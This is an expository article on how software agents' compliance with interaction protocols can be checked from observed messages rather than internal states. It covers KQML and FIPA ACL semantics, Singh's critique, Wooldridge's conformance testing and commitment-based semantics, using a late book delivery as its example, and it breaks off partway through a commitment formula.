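# Verifying agent interaction by observed behaviour rather than internal state

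## Agents, messages and protocols: the background

In computer science, an agent is a program that acts on its own for some party and can refuse what others ask of it. Examples are a program that buys books for a customer and one that settles trades for a bank. Agents that interact need rules, and eventually someone wants to check whether they followed them. An inspector with access to the programs could read them. Without that access, the inspector can only watch what the agents send, receive and do, and compare it with the rules. This is verification by observed behaviour, and researchers on multi-agent systems (systems in which several agents interact) have worked on it since the 1990s.

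Unlike ordinary software components, agents can refuse requests. In object-oriented programming, an object's method runs when a caller invokes it, but an agent decides for itself whether to do what another agent requests, as Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) explain in their lecture slides.

### Open systems and their rules

Refusal causes little trouble while one owner controls everything. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013) use a banking example to show when it becomes a problem. When a bank runs a transaction over several of its own databases in different cities, standard concurrency control keeps them consistent as long as each behaves exactly as specified. The bank can ensure that because it owns them all. But when the bank settles a trade with a second bank, the two have different internal processes and possibly conflicting goals,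 and neither can force the other to do anything. The best they can do is agree on rules that guarantee a correct settlement if both banks follow them properly.

Autonomy and heterogeneity make the second case harder. Autonomy means that each agent may act independently of the others, though perhaps not perfectly so. Heterogeneity includes differences in programming languages and platforms, and Chopra and colleagues also count differences in goals and business policies. An open system is one whose agents come from different owners and designers and keep their internals private. The reason for this privacy is usually commercial. For example, a seller would be at a disadvantage in a negotiation if buyers could read its pricing code.

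A protocol is the set of shared rules for an interaction among agents. Designers normally write protocols for roles, such as buyer and seller, rather than for particular agents, so that agents unknown at design time can join later. There are protocols for auctions, negotiation and virtual marketplaces, and newer ones such as A2A and MCP connect agents built on language models with each other and with tools. A history, or trace, is the time-ordered record of events observed during an interaction, mainly messages sent and received. Checking compliance means comparing a history with the protocol.

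Agents' behaviour can be checked against a protocol only if the protocol defines what each message means as well as the order of messages. Suppose a seller sends a message containing a book's title and the figure $12. It could be an offer to sell at that price, an estimate, or a report of what the last customer paid. If the seller's designer meant it as a report and the buyer's designer read it as an offer, the buyer may send money and never receive the book, even though both programs run exactly as their designers intended. Within one company, someone would notice and edit one of the programs. In an open system, nobody has the authority to edit both, and even a complete log of the messages will not show which designer was right.

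Chopra and colleagues make the same point about the two banks. A traditional settlement protocol describes a flow of messages and leaves each bank to interpret them. It does not specify what settling a trade means, which is that each bank has now done what it owed the other under the trade. Chopra and colleagues propose stating that meaning publicly in the protocol, so that it does not depend only on the agents' internal states.

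### Saying as doing

The designers of the first agent languages took their idea of a message from speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language. Its founder, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, lectured at Harvard in 1955 against the assumption that the purpose of a statement is always to describe some fact, truly or falsely. *How to Do Things with Words* (Austin, 1962) gives counterexamples. Someone who smashes a bottle against the stem of a ship and says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" is naming the ship, not reporting a fact. Saying "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" makes a bet, as long as somebody takes it. Austin called such utterances performatives. Saying them performs an act if the circumstances are right (a passer-by cannot name the ship). Later in the lectures, he argued that making a plain statement is also an act.

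Promises are the case most relevant to agents. Austin held that a person who says "I promise" with no intention of performing has still promised, though in bad faith. He rejected the idea that the real promise is an inward act that the words merely report, since it would give anyone who fails to pay up on a bet the excuse of not having meant it. He preferred the saying "our word is our bond". Austin had also heard that under the American law of evidence a witness may repeat somebody else's performative words where other reported talk would be inadmissible hearsay, because the law regards them as something the speaker did.

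Later work divided the speech act into two parts, a content and a force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry gives the examples "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut". All three share the content that the door is shut, but the first has the force of a question, the second a command and the third an assertion. John Searle, Austin's student, and Daniel Vanderveken later divided force into seven features, one of which is the state of mind that the act expresses. An assertion expresses a belief and a promise expresses an intention, and the act is sincere only if the speaker is in that state.

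Speech act theory's split between force and content gave computer scientists a message format in which a small set of message types could each go with any content. *Agent Communication* (Chopra and Singh, 2012) illustrates this by putting "I inform that", "I request that" and "I promise that" in front of the same words, "the door is open". In the version of the theory that agent research adopted, as *Social Aspects* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) describes it, a speaker typically acts to bring about some mental state in a listener. The attempt can fail, as a physical action can, because listeners generally control their own minds.

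### KQML and FIPA ACL

Two standard languages came out of this. The older, KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), grew out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a consortium mostly of AI researchers that began around 1990 with modest funding from US government agencies and aimed to let knowledge-based systems share knowledge. Labrou and Finin's *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* describes a KQML message as having three layers. The content layer holds what the sender wants to convey, in whatever language the programs prefer, and KQML software ignores it except to find where it ends. The communication layer holds the names of the sender and receiver and a label that ties a reply to its query. The message layer names the speech act, which KQML calls a performative after Austin, and the language and vocabulary of the content.

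In their sample exchange, one agent asks a stock server for IBM's share price. It sends a message of type *ask-one*, whose content is the price of IBM with a blank where the number should go. The server replies with a *tell* that fills the blank with 114. Both messages carry the label "ibm-stock", so the asking agent can match the answer to its question even if it has other queries outstanding.

A community of agents could add performatives to those KQML reserved, and an agent needed to handle only one or two, but anyone who implemented a reserved performative had to do so in the agreed way. However, for its first few years KQML defined that way only informally and partially. Labrou and Finin later supplied a more formal account.

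FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, was a more organised attempt. The word "physical" was included to cover robots. FIPA was a non-profit standards body, and telecommunications and electronics companies were among its earliest and most active participants. It had 56 members by June 2002 and is now part of the IEEE Computer Society. Messages in its agent communication language, FIPA ACL, look almost exactly like KQML messages. FIPA (2002) standardised a library of 22 message types, called communicative acts, several of which are for bargaining. In one worked example, an agent sends a *cfp*, a call for proposals, for the sale of 50 boxes of plums at a price under 10. The reply is a *propose* that names a price of $5, and an *accept-proposal* would complete the deal.

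A companion standard on message structure, also from FIPA (2002), lists thirteen fields that a message may have, of which only the type of act is compulsory. Some of the optional fields help anyone who later reads the record. A globally unique conversation identifier marks every message that belongs to one interaction, so a reader can separate the plum deal from the two agents' other conversations. Another field gives the latest time by which the sender would like a reply. The field that names the protocol in use is also optional, but FIPA warns that leaving protocols out and relying only on the meanings of individual messages is "an extremely ambitious undertaking".

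Experience with implementations bears out the standards body's statement about its own definitions. According to Labrou and Finin, programmers came to say they were "using KQML" if their software could compose and parse the messages and queue them for delivery. The official meanings used logics that often had no efficient implementation, or could not be computed at all, so a programmer would most likely rely on intuition about what *tell* or *inform* should do. The standards did not cover such working conventions, and small differences in them were a large part of why two systems that used the same language often could not work together. Chopra and Singh also blame the fixed list of message types, because applications vary too much for one broad meaning per type, and developers therefore add further meanings without documenting them.

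### Two kinds of meaning

Both languages have a mentalistic semantics, which defines a message by the beliefs and intentions of its sender and receiver. In FIPA's library, an agent that sends an *inform* believes the content and intends the receiver to believe it too, and the formal conditions refine this. Even *accept-proposal*, which looks like the closing of a contract, is defined as informing the other agent that the sender intends that agent to perform the action once the stated conditions hold. Searle's sincerity condition has thus become part of the definition of the message.

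A social semantics defines a message by its publicly visible effect on the relations between agents. An offer to sell, for example, creates a commitment: the seller owes the buyer delivery if the buyer pays, whatever the seller's program holds in memory at the time. This is much closer to Austin's account of promising. Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, argued for the change on the ground that nobody can uniformly determine the beliefs and intentions of agents that different people built in different ways. FIPA acknowledged in an annex to its library that it had not solved the problem of showing that a given agent conforms to the formal definitions.

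### The late book

A small purchase will serve to compare the methods. A buyer agent and a seller agent, with different owners, trade under a protocol that has two deadlines. Once the buyer accepts a quote, payment is due within three days of the acceptance. Once the payment arrives, delivery is due within five days of the payment. One run of the protocol goes like this:

| Day | Event | Latest day allowed |
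|---|---|---|
| 0 | The seller quotes $12 for a book | – |
| 1 | The buyer accepts the quote | – |
| 3 | The payment arrives | 4 |
| 9 | The seller delivers the book | 8 |

The buyer paid a day before the deadline, and the book came a day late. The seller program may have scheduled the parcel for day 6 and then run into a fault at the warehouse, or its designer may have written it to put small orders last whenever a larger one comes in, regardless of deadlines. The table would be the same in both cases. A marketplace operator called in to settle the buyer's complaint has the protocol and these four events, but no access to either program. What can an outsider establish from these events alone?

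## The argument that beliefs and intentions cannot be checked from outside

What the operator can establish depends on what the seller's messages mean. Suppose the two agents use FIPA ACL and the quote on day 0 is a *propose*. FIPA defines that act by intentions. The seller informs the buyer that it will intend to deliver on those terms once the buyer intends it to. A seller that formed this intention and then had a fault at the warehouse has satisfied the definition. But the operator cannot tell from the four events whether a program that always puts small orders last ever intended to deliver by day 8, and reading the program might not settle it either.

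An outside observer may have no access to an agent's internal state, and even with access, there may be no definite answer about what the agent believes or intends. Critics of FIPA's approach have usually raised these problems together, but the two problems support different conclusions about what a standard can require.

### What the sender of an *inform* must believe

Many of FIPA's other acts, including *propose*, *agree* and *accept-proposal*, are special cases of *inform*, so any trouble in testing *inform* spreads to them. FIPA (2002) states the conditions for agent *i* to inform agent *j* of a proposition φ in two lines:

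```
FP:  Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
RE:  Bⱼφ
```

FP stands for the feasibility preconditions, which must hold for the sender to perform the act. RE is the rational effect, the result an agent would choose the act to achieve. Bᵢφ means that *i* believes φ, and Bifⱼφ means that *j* either believes φ or believes it false. Uⱼφ means that *j* is unsure of φ but thinks it more likely than not, and Uifⱼφ means that *j* has this attitude towards either φ or its negation. So the sender must believe φ and must not believe that the receiver already has an opinion about it, even a tentative one. The rational effect is that the receiver believes φ.

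In an annex to its draft of October 2000, FIPA explains where the two preconditions come from. The first concerns ability, since an agent cannot sincerely assert what it does not believe. The second concerns relevance and follows the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims of conversation tell a cooperative speaker to give as much information as the occasion needs and to keep to the point. (The two lines are a simplification. The full theoretical version also restricts what *i* believes about what *j* believes about what *i* believes, and so on along a chain.)

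Suppose the seller informs the buyer that the book is in stock, and someone checks the warehouse. If the shelf is empty, the statement was false, but this does not prove a violation, because the seller may have relied on an outdated stock list and believed what it sent. Finding the book there does not prove compliance either, since the seller may have guessed.

The condition about the receiver is no easier to test. FIPA notes that the sender need not find out what the receiver knows, and must only withhold a message if it already knows that the receiver has the information. A log of the seller sending the same *inform* twice does not prove a violation, because the receiver was free to disbelieve the first message and the seller may have thought the receiver did. The rational effect cannot serve as a test either, because whether the receiver comes to believe φ depends on its trust in the sender,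 and neither agent breaks a rule if the receiver does not believe it.

An observer can occasionally detect an insincere sender from a log. In FIPA's logic of belief, an agent cannot believe both a proposition and its negation. If the seller tells one buyer that the book is in stock and at the same moment tells another that it is not, at least one of the messages broke the sincerity condition. Singh mentions contradictory statements as a possible sign of insincerity. However, the observer cannot tell which message was insincere, and if a few minutes passed between them, the seller may have updated its records.

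FIPA's annex does contain a rule for observers. It entitles an agent that sees a communicative act to believe that the preconditions of the act hold, apart from any that refer to time:

```
⊨ Bᵢ(Done(a) ⇒ FP(a))
```

Anyone who sees the seller send its *inform* may therefore conclude that the seller believes the book is in stock. This inference is reasonable among agents already known to be honest, but using it to test compliance would be circular, because every message would pass. In a footnote, FIPA acknowledges that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, and leaves such cases outside the specification. The definitions are still binding. An agent need not implement *inform*, but if it does, it must follow the definition.

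### Singh's argument

In work from 1998 and 1999, Singh turned these difficulties into a general argument against defining messages by mental states. Singh reasoned that agents from different designers can understand each other only if their language is normative, meaning that correctly built agents must comply with it. When an exchange breaks down, the parties need to find out which agent failed to comply, and Singh considered a standard useless if it gave them no way to do so.

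The next premise is that a compliance test needs a public perspective. One can interpret a message from the perspective of the sender, the receiver, or the society around them, which includes any other observer. If the verdict depends on the sender's private interpretation, only the sender can judge whether it complied. Designers may still think in terms of beliefs and intentions when they build an agent, but they do so to make its public behaviour meet the standard.

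The remaining premise is that beliefs and intentions are not public. Singh argues that nobody can verify them without access to the agent's internal construction, and that under the theories of the time, even someone who knew every detail of that construction could not uniquely determine what the agent believed or intended.

Singh illustrates the second ground with an agent called Avi, which sends another agent, Bob, the message *inform(raining)*. Does Avi believe that it is raining? If an agent believes this only when its program holds the string "raining" in a data structure named "beliefs", then most practical agents, which have no such structure, have no beliefs and could never comply. Even if two agents had identical belief structures, the rest of their code might make them act so differently that one would hesitate to credit them with the same beliefs. If no explicit representation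 is required, however, anyone can claim anything about Avi's beliefs. The intentional stance, the doctrine that one can describe any system in terms of beliefs and intentions, does not help, because it allows many descriptions of Avi and provides no procedure for choosing the right one.

That leaves only the designer's word. If Avi complies because its designer meant it to, a designer can establish compliance by adding a source code comment that says the program is correct. Singh finds this incoherent because compliance would then depend on the documentation rather than on the agent's design or behaviour.

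FIPA's definition also leaves it unclear what happened if Avi sent the message without believing it. A precondition of *inform* was missing, so perhaps Avi informed nobody. But Bob received the message and may have cancelled a picnic because of it. Singh holds that something obviously takes place when agents communicate, whether or not they have the "right" beliefs and intentions.

The problem comes partly from the standard's history. FIPA built on Arcol, a language that France Télécom developed in the early 1990s for a program that converses with a human user. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* proposed standardising Arcol together with three "cooperative reaction protocols". Arcol's designers could safely assume sincerity because a program that exists to help its user has little reason to deceive that user, but the assumption fails in a marketplace.

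Arcol's relevance condition causes problems even between honest agents. It requires the sender to believe that the receiver does not yet believe the content of the message. Suppose Avi and Bob have negotiated a price, and Avi says "Okay, so the price is $5" to conclude the negotiation formally. Avi believes that Bob already agrees, so Arcol forbids the message. FIPA relaxed the condition, but its rules still exclude this message. Avi cannot use an *inform*, because it thinks Bob already has a view. A *confirm* requires Avi to believe that Bob is uncertain, and a *disconfirm* is for contradicting something that Avi thinks is false. FIPA wrote the conditions so that no two of these acts would fit the same situation, but none of them fits when the receiver already agrees. An observer could not detect Avi's violation, because it depends on what Avi thinks Bob thinks.

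A bidder at Sotheby's is liable for the price whether or not they intended to pay. Singh notes that a raised hand at an auction counts as a bid regardless of what the person meant by it, and that clicking "submit" on a shopping site likewise authorises a credit card charge. If a bid required an intention, anyone who regretted a purchase could claim not to have had one, an excuse Austin wanted to deny to people who lose bets. Auction houses avoid the problem by fixing in advance which visible act counts as a bid.

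### Four criteria and what they exclude

In the 1999 paper, Singh sets four criteria for the semantics of an agent language and argues that every existing candidate fails at least one.

| Criterion | Requirement | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | The definition is precise enough to guide implementers and to give assurance about software | Descriptions in English |
| Declarative | It describes what is to hold and leaves open how | Finite-state machines |
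| Verifiable | One can determine whether an agent is acting according to it | Definitions by belief and intention |
| Meaningful | It rests on some intuitive grasp of communication | Finite-state machines, formal grammars, and temporal logic applied to bare message names |

A finite-state machine here is a diagram of states in which each permitted message leads from one state to the next. If the diagram allows an *accept* only after a *quote*, any observer can easily check a log to see whether the agents kept to that order. But one could replace *quote* and *accept* with arbitrary labels without changing the diagram's structure, and it doesn't specify what the seller owes the buyer after an acceptance. Singh includes the fourth criterion because, without it, designers could satisfy the demand for verifiability by specifying only the order of messages, and could invent new message types without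 limit.

FIPA's definition of *inform* is formal and declarative, and it captures something people recognise as informing. The only criterion it fails is verifiability. Combining meaning with verifiability is difficult, and Singh hopes to do it with commitments.

Singh's own semantics still includes a form of sincerity, since an agent that informs another is also publicly committed to believing what it sent. Singh concedes that checking this commitment means inferring the agent's beliefs from its later messages and actions, which cannot be done reliably without significant assumptions about its design. Nobody can safely make those assumptions in an open system, so Singh excludes this part of the meaning from use there.

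### Wooldridge's test starts from the program

Singh asks what an outsider can determine, whereas Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, gives the examiner the program. Wooldridge defines the conformance testing problem as determining whether a program πᵢ respects the defined semantics of a communication language whenever it communicates in that language. Checking that the messages are well formed is trivial. To check their meaning, the examiner treats the condition on the sender as a specification, for example "whenever this program sends *inform* φ, it believes φ", and tries to prove that the program satisfies it. Computer scientists do this routinely with other specifications.

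Wooldridge pointed out in 1998 that nobody understood how to attribute beliefs and intentions of FIPA's kind to a program. Without an account of when a program believes φ, an examiner has no definite claim to prove. *Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming* cites both Wooldridge and Singh for this problem, but also mentions an arguable advantage of defining messages by mental states, which is that the definitions are neutral about the internal structure of agents. This neutrality also makes the definitions hard to test, because they do not specify what an examiner should look for in a particular program.

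Wooldridge addresses this problem by replacing belief with a notion of knowledge from the theory of distributed computing. A program's local state is the point it has reached in its code and the current values of its variables. A global state combines the local states of all the programs. Program *i* cannot distinguish two global states if its local state is the same in both. Program *i* knows φ, written Kᵢφ, if φ is true in every global state that *i* cannot distinguish from the present one.

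For example, a program whose variable *x* holds 7 knows that *x* is greater than 6, because *x* is 7 in every state that looks the same to that program. It need not store the sentence "*x* is greater than 6" anywhere, and it needs no data structure for beliefs. The rule for *inform* is then short:

```
doᵢ(informᵢ,ⱼ(φ)) ⇒ Kᵢφ
```

Whenever *i* informs *j* of φ, *i* must know φ. The language has three other message types. An agent that sends *ask-whether* must not know whether φ is true. One that sends *commit* must know that it will perform a given action before a given condition comes true, and one that sends *refrain* must know that it will not perform the action before the condition comes true. As in FIPA's library, each message also has a rational effect, which receivers do not have to bring about. Wooldridge presents the language as a proof of concept, not a proposed standard.

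The worked example in the paper is a program of eight lines, here put mostly into words:

```
0:  set x to 5
1:  if x is 5, jump to line 3
2:  send inform (x ≠ 5)
3:  send refrain: no "inform (x > 6)" until x is 7
4:  if x exceeds 6, jump to line 7
5:  add 1 to x
6:  jump back to line 4
7:  send inform (x > 6)
```

The program sets *x* to 5 and jumps over line 2, so it never sends that message. At line 3 it commits not to announce that *x* exceeds 6 until *x* equals 7. The loop then runs twice, raising *x* to 6 and then to 7, and the program sends the announcement. Because *x* is now 7, the program knows that *x* exceeds 6 and has kept its commitment. To prove this formally, one derives from the program a set of logical formulas that describe its behaviour, adds the principle that a program knows the values of its own variables, and shows that the rules for the message types follow.

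Singh's dilemma was that belief either requires a special data structure or can be anything one likes. Wooldridge's definition of knowledge avoids both problems. It uses the mental term "knows" as shorthand for a fact about program states, so it requires no special structure, and two examiners with the same code and the same model of the system cannot disagree about what it means.

This exact definition of knowledge makes Wooldridge's rules hard to satisfy. An agent can know only what is true, because the present state is one of those in which φ must hold. The seller with the outdated stock list therefore breaks Wooldridge's rule, although its honest mistake complied with FIPA's. The rule for *commit* is stricter. A seller that promises to dispatch a parcel by day 8 must know that it will. If a warehouse fault can stop it, some possible run of the system breaks the rule and the program does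 not conform, so few sellers of physical goods could promise anything under this rule.

But the same strictness lets an outsider draw some conclusions from behaviour. If the seller sent a *commit* to deliver by day 8 and delivered on day 9, the operator can conclude from the delivery date, without examining the seller's states, that the seller did not know it would deliver on time, whatever the cause of the delay. On-time delivery does not show that the seller did know, because it may have promised without knowing that it could deliver by then.

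An observer still needs the program to establish conformance. If lines 4 to 6 are deleted from the example, the program sets *x* to 5, sends the *refrain*, and then immediately sends *inform (x > 6)*. Its announcement is false and it has broken its undertaking. Yet it sends the same two messages in the same order as the original, and *x* is a private variable, so someone who sees only the messages cannot tell it from the conforming program, except possibly by timing.

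One agent's code may not be enough to verify its claims, either. Wooldridge derives the description of a system's behaviour from all its programs running together, and whether agent *i* knows something about agent *j* depends on which states *j* can be in. A seller willing to disclose its program could prove its claims about its own variables, but it might also need the buyer's program to prove claims about the buyer.

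### Which version of the argument holds

The strong version of the argument is that mental terms have no definite meaning when applied to programs. Wooldridge's construction refutes this as a general claim by giving one mental term exact truth conditions. The claim was still a fair objection to the standard as FIPA wrote it, though a better definition could always answer it. Wooldridge did not show how to find FIPA's beliefs and intentions in a program, but used a different notion instead. Even *commit*, in Wooldridge's language, involves only knowledge of what the agent will do, not intention.

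The weaker version is that the other party cannot access an agent's mental states, however well they are defined. This version succeeds because two programs with different knowledge can produce the same messages, as the shortened program shows. It is also enough to support Singh's conclusion. If a standard must let strangers test each other's compliance, and they can see only each other's messages and actions, then compliance can depend only on those messages and actions.

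The argument holds only where the programs are private. A company that owns all the agents in a system can inspect them, as could a regulator with a right to see the code. Model checkers, which automatically search through the states of a formal model, can do some of that work. Anyone can also observe what an agent has publicly expressed, which is why Gaudou, Herzig and Longin try to reconcile the mentalist and social camps with a logic of publicly expressed information.

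A defender of FIPA could also argue that an untestable standard is still useful because it can guide an honest designer. Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings (2004) take roughly this view in *Verifying the Contract Net Protocol*. They call belief logic "a useful ideal" that lets a designer reason about information inside an agent. They keep the sincerity condition but drop the condition about what the receiver already believes, which they treat as a convention of human conversation that software need not follow. They use these simpler definitions to analyse the contract net, a protocol in which a manager calls for proposals and awards work to the contractors it chooses. They prove that the protocol terminates and that the participants' beliefs about the outcome are consistent.

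They also argue that the alternative, a semantics based on commitments, concentrates on making and discharging agreements and discourages interactions in which agents share experience or build up a picture of their environment. This objection has some force. When two weather stations exchange readings, the main concern is whether the readings are right, and it is less obvious what commitments either station has to the other.

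But Paurobally and colleagues obtain their proofs by assuming sincerity and trust among the agents as axioms. A designer can assume this of their own agents, but a buyer has no grounds to assume it of an unknown seller. Singh's practical advice is that developers can use beliefs and intentions to design their own agents, as long as they do not expect to know the beliefs and intentions of other people's agents. Both the buyer's and the seller's agents belong to other people, so the marketplace operator has to decide the buyer's complaint from the quote, the acceptance, the payment and the late parcel.

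## Commitments: giving messages a public meaning

The operator can decide the complaint if the protocol specifies in advance how each of the four events changes what the buyer and the seller owe each other. A social semantics defines these changes in terms of commitments. Researchers call them social commitments when they need to distinguish them from an agent's private resolve to stick to a plan.

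### Debtor, creditor, condition, result

*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) defines a commitment as a relation between three agents and a proposition. The debtor is responsible to the creditor for making the proposition true. The third agent, the context group, is the organisation within which the two interact, and it rules on their disputes. In the book purchase, the context group is the marketplace.

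Most promises in business have an "if" in them. In a later logic of commitments, Singh, in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, therefore took the conditional form as basic:

```
C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)
```

The debtor commits to the creditor that if the condition holds, it will bring about the result. An unconditional commitment is one whose condition is simply "true". (The context group still exists, but this notation omits it.)

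Conditional commitments let agents get past a standoff. Winikoff's *Designing Commitment-Based Agent Interactions* gives the example of a venue manager who will book a room only once the meeting's organiser has paid, and an organiser who will pay only once the room is booked, so neither acts first. The organiser can safely commit to paying if the manager books the room, and the manager can accept that commitment instead of payment up front.

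A commitment can exist regardless of what the debtor wants. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats has committed to carrying each of the 120 passengers, although it cannot have the goal of getting them all on board. Singh uses this case in *Commitments in multiagent systems* to distinguish commitments from goals. If 20 passengers don't turn up, the airline breaks no commitment, but if more than 100 arrive, it has to compensate some of them.

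The logic covers practical commitments, in which the debtor undertakes to bring something about, and dialectical commitments, in which it asserts that something is true. A stock quote can be either, since it may report the current price or offer to sell at that price. A seller's "$12" is ambiguous in the same way, and a protocol that states which commitment the message creates removes the ambiguity for both designers.

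### The life of a commitment

An observer can work out the state of a commitment from recorded events and the date:

| State | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Conditional | Neither the condition nor the result has come true, and the condition still can |
| Detached | The condition has come true, so the debtor now owes the result |
| Satisfied | The result has come true |
| Expired | The condition did not come true and no longer can |
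| Violated | The condition came true, but the result did not and no longer can |

A commitment can go from conditional to satisfied without being detached. Singh assumes no fixed order between the condition and the result, so a seller who ships a book before the buyer pays has satisfied the commitment to ship it upon payment.

A condition may also come true in parts. Suppose a pharmacy commits to delivering a medicine if the customer pays and shows a prescription. Once the customer has shown the prescription, the pharmacy's commitment depends on payment alone. Singh states this as a postulate, here together with the one for satisfaction (*r* and *s* are conditions, *u* is the result, and the debtor and creditor are left out):

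```
Partial detachment:   C(r ∧ s, u) ∧ r  →  C(s, u)
Discharge:            u  →  ¬C(r, u)
```

Some earlier systems also had a rule that a commitment disappears once its condition holds. Singh rejects this rule because an unconditional commitment in this notation has the condition "true", which always holds, so the rule would delete every unconditional commitment.

The pharmacy example works only if its propositions are stable, meaning that they remain true once they become true. In logic, *r* ∧ *s* means that both are true at the same moment, and a customer who shows a prescription on Monday and pays on Tuesday may never do both at once. Singh therefore uses stable propositions such as "the customer has shown a prescription", rather than "the customer is showing a prescription". Stable propositions also make a commitment less sensitive to delays and to the order in which messages arrive.

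If a seller owes delivery "eventually", no finite record can show a violation, because the book might still come tomorrow. An observer can establish a violation only if there is a deadline or an agreed end to the whole interaction. Singh's logic has no clock times, and Singh notes that many applications would need timestamps and durations added to it.

### Six operations, and who may perform them

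Agents change commitments through six operations. In the 1999 ontology, Singh assigns most of them to particular parties:

| Operation | Effect | Who may perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Brings the commitment into force | The debtor, often by taking on a role |
| Discharge | Satisfies the commitment | The debtor, by bringing about the result |
| Cancel | Revokes the commitment | The debtor, subject to the group's policies |
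| Release | Frees the debtor, with neither success nor failure | The creditor or the context group |
| Delegate | Replaces the debtor with another agent | The new debtor or the context group |
| Assign | Replaces the creditor with another agent | The present creditor, if authorised, or the context group |

Agents can perform five of these simply by sending the right message in the right circumstances, which makes them performatives in Austin's sense. Discharge is different. A seller cannot deliver a book by announcing that it hereby delivers it, so the operator's record must include deliveries as well as messages. (A commitment to send a message is an exception, since sending the message discharges it.)

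The definition of delegation has changed. *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* (Yolum and Singh, 2002) lets the current debtor delegate a commitment, so a customer can make a bank responsible for a payment by passing the payment order to the bank. Under the 1999 definition, the bank or the context group would have to make that change. Suppose the seller had sent a message on day 5 stating that a courier now owed the delivery. The operator would hold the courier responsible for the late book under the 2002 rule, but would still hold the seller responsible under the 1999 rule unless the courier had taken on the duty. A protocol therefore has to specify which rule applies before anyone can use its logs to determine who is responsible.

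Another dispute is over whether the creditor must consent. Cristiano Castelfranchi, who helped to develop the idea of social commitment, holds that a commitment exists only once the creditor has accepted it. Otherwise, an agent could use commitments to make threats, by "committing" to harm another agent. Singh replies that the creditor of an unwelcome commitment can ignore it or release the debtor, and that requiring acceptance does not fit ordinary trade. A customer may leave an offer unanswered for a week and then buy on its terms, and the offer is valid the whole time. A professor who posts a letter offering a student an assistantship is committed from that moment, and Singh points out that anyone can prove the commitment by producing the letter. Singh's rule therefore makes commitments easier for an outside observer to verify, because a single message from the debtor is enough evidence.

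Cancelling looks like a loophole. If a debtor can revoke a commitment at will, the seller could cancel on the evening of day 8 and owe nothing when the deadline passes. Singh does let debtors cancel, because agents sometimes cannot keep a commitment and need some freedom to change course. Metacommitments, which are commitments about other commitments, limit this freedom. For example, a marketplace could require every seller to accept this one on joining:

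```
C(seller, marketplace,
  seller cancels an order after payment,
  seller refunds the buyer within 2 days)
```

In that case, a seller that cancels no longer has a duty to deliver but takes on a duty to refund. A group can also forbid cancellation altogether, or let an agent cancel one commitment only if it also cancels another. In Singh's account, metacommitments are the norms of a society, and members create ordinary commitments within them.

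A merchant can still cancel a commitment that is covered by metacommitments. Singh contrasts regulation, which attaches consequences to bad behaviour, with regimentation, which makes it impossible, and argues that only regulation suits agents that nobody else controls. The context group decides the consequences. It may accept the cancellation if a tsunami destroyed the factory and the merchant refunds the customer, but it may expel a merchant from the marketplace for cancelling because it can now charge more.

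### Six message types in terms of commitments

With commitments available, Singh could redefine the message types that FIPA had defined by beliefs and intentions. The starting point was the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone who communicates makes three claims: that the communication is true, that it is sincere and that the speaker is justified in making it. A listener can challenge each of these claims, so they are public even when they concern something private. Singh turned them into objective, subjective and practical commitments. In words, with *x* as the sender and *y* as the receiver, the definitions are:

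| Message | Objective commitment | Subjective commitment | Practical commitment of *x* to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| inform *p* | *x* to *y*: *p* is true | *x* to *y*: *x* believes *p* | *x* has reason to know *p* |
| request *p* | *y* to *x*: *p* will come about | *y* to *x*: *y* intends *p* | *y* will become committed to *p* |
| promise *p* | *x* to *y*: *p* will come about | *x* to *y*: *x* intends *p* | *x* can make *p* happen |
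| permit *p* | *x* to *y*: *p* may come about | *x* to *y*: *x* does not intend that *p* never happen | *x* can free *y* from any duty to avoid *p* |
| forbid *p* | *y* to *x*: *p* will not come about | *y* to *x*: *y* does not intend *p* | The message itself commits *y* to avoiding *p* |
| declare *p* | *x* to *y*: *p* is true | *x* to *y*: *x* intends *p* | Saying so makes *p* true |

The objective column makes *inform* testable. When a seller informs the buyer that a book is in stock, it commits to the statement being true. An empty shelf therefore proves a violation, though it proved nothing under FIPA's definition. An honest mistake is also a violation, as it is under Wooldridge's rule, but here the examiner needs to see only the shelf, not the program.

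The practical column rules out lucky guesses. Its formula for *inform* requires the content to be true in every situation similar to one in which the agent sends the message. A seller that guessed correctly has kept its objective commitment but not its practical one. An outsider can hardly observe all similar situations, so Singh leaves practical claims to the judgement of the context group. Singh excludes the subjective column from open systems.

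The entry for *request* looks wrong. Its objective commitment makes the receiver the debtor, although the receiver has done nothing yet. If the entry is read literally, a buyer could send "request: deliver the book free of charge" and the seller would at once owe a free book. If the seller refused, an observer using this table to track commitments would report a violation, even though the seller had never agreed to anything.

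Singh's own commentary does not support the literal reading. Singh explains there that the sender of a request *expects* the receiver to commit, but that this expectation is not part of the objective meaning. Singh adds that an explicit acceptance is needed to ensure the receiver is committed, unless the social context already supplies the commitment. In a later essay, Singh says that a distinguishing feature of commitments is that they can be traced to something the debtor itself communicated. By that standard, the table's entry holds only where the receiver has agreed in advance to honour such requests, for instance by taking a job that requires it. The entry for *forbid* needs the same restriction.

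The practical entry for *request* is also too strong for ordinary trade. It commits the sender, towards the group, to the claim that the receiver will eventually take on the commitment, but a buyer asking for a discount makes no such claim. If the seller refuses, the buyer has broken a commitment merely by asking. The simplest repair is for a request to create no commitment unless a metacommitment covers it, and for the receiver's acceptance to create one. This also fits Singh's treatment of the "conversation for action", a protocol by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores in which one party makes a request and the other promises, refuses or makes a counter-offer. Singh observes that the separate step of promising becomes unnecessary if a metacommitment guarantees that the second party will honour the request, so the step is still needed when there is no such metacommitment.

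### The late book as two commitments

The book purchase needs two commitments. The quote creates one for the seller, and the acceptance creates one for the buyer:

```
C(seller, buyer,
  accepted ∧ paid within 3 days of acceptance,
  delivered no later than 5 days after payment)

C(buyer, seller,
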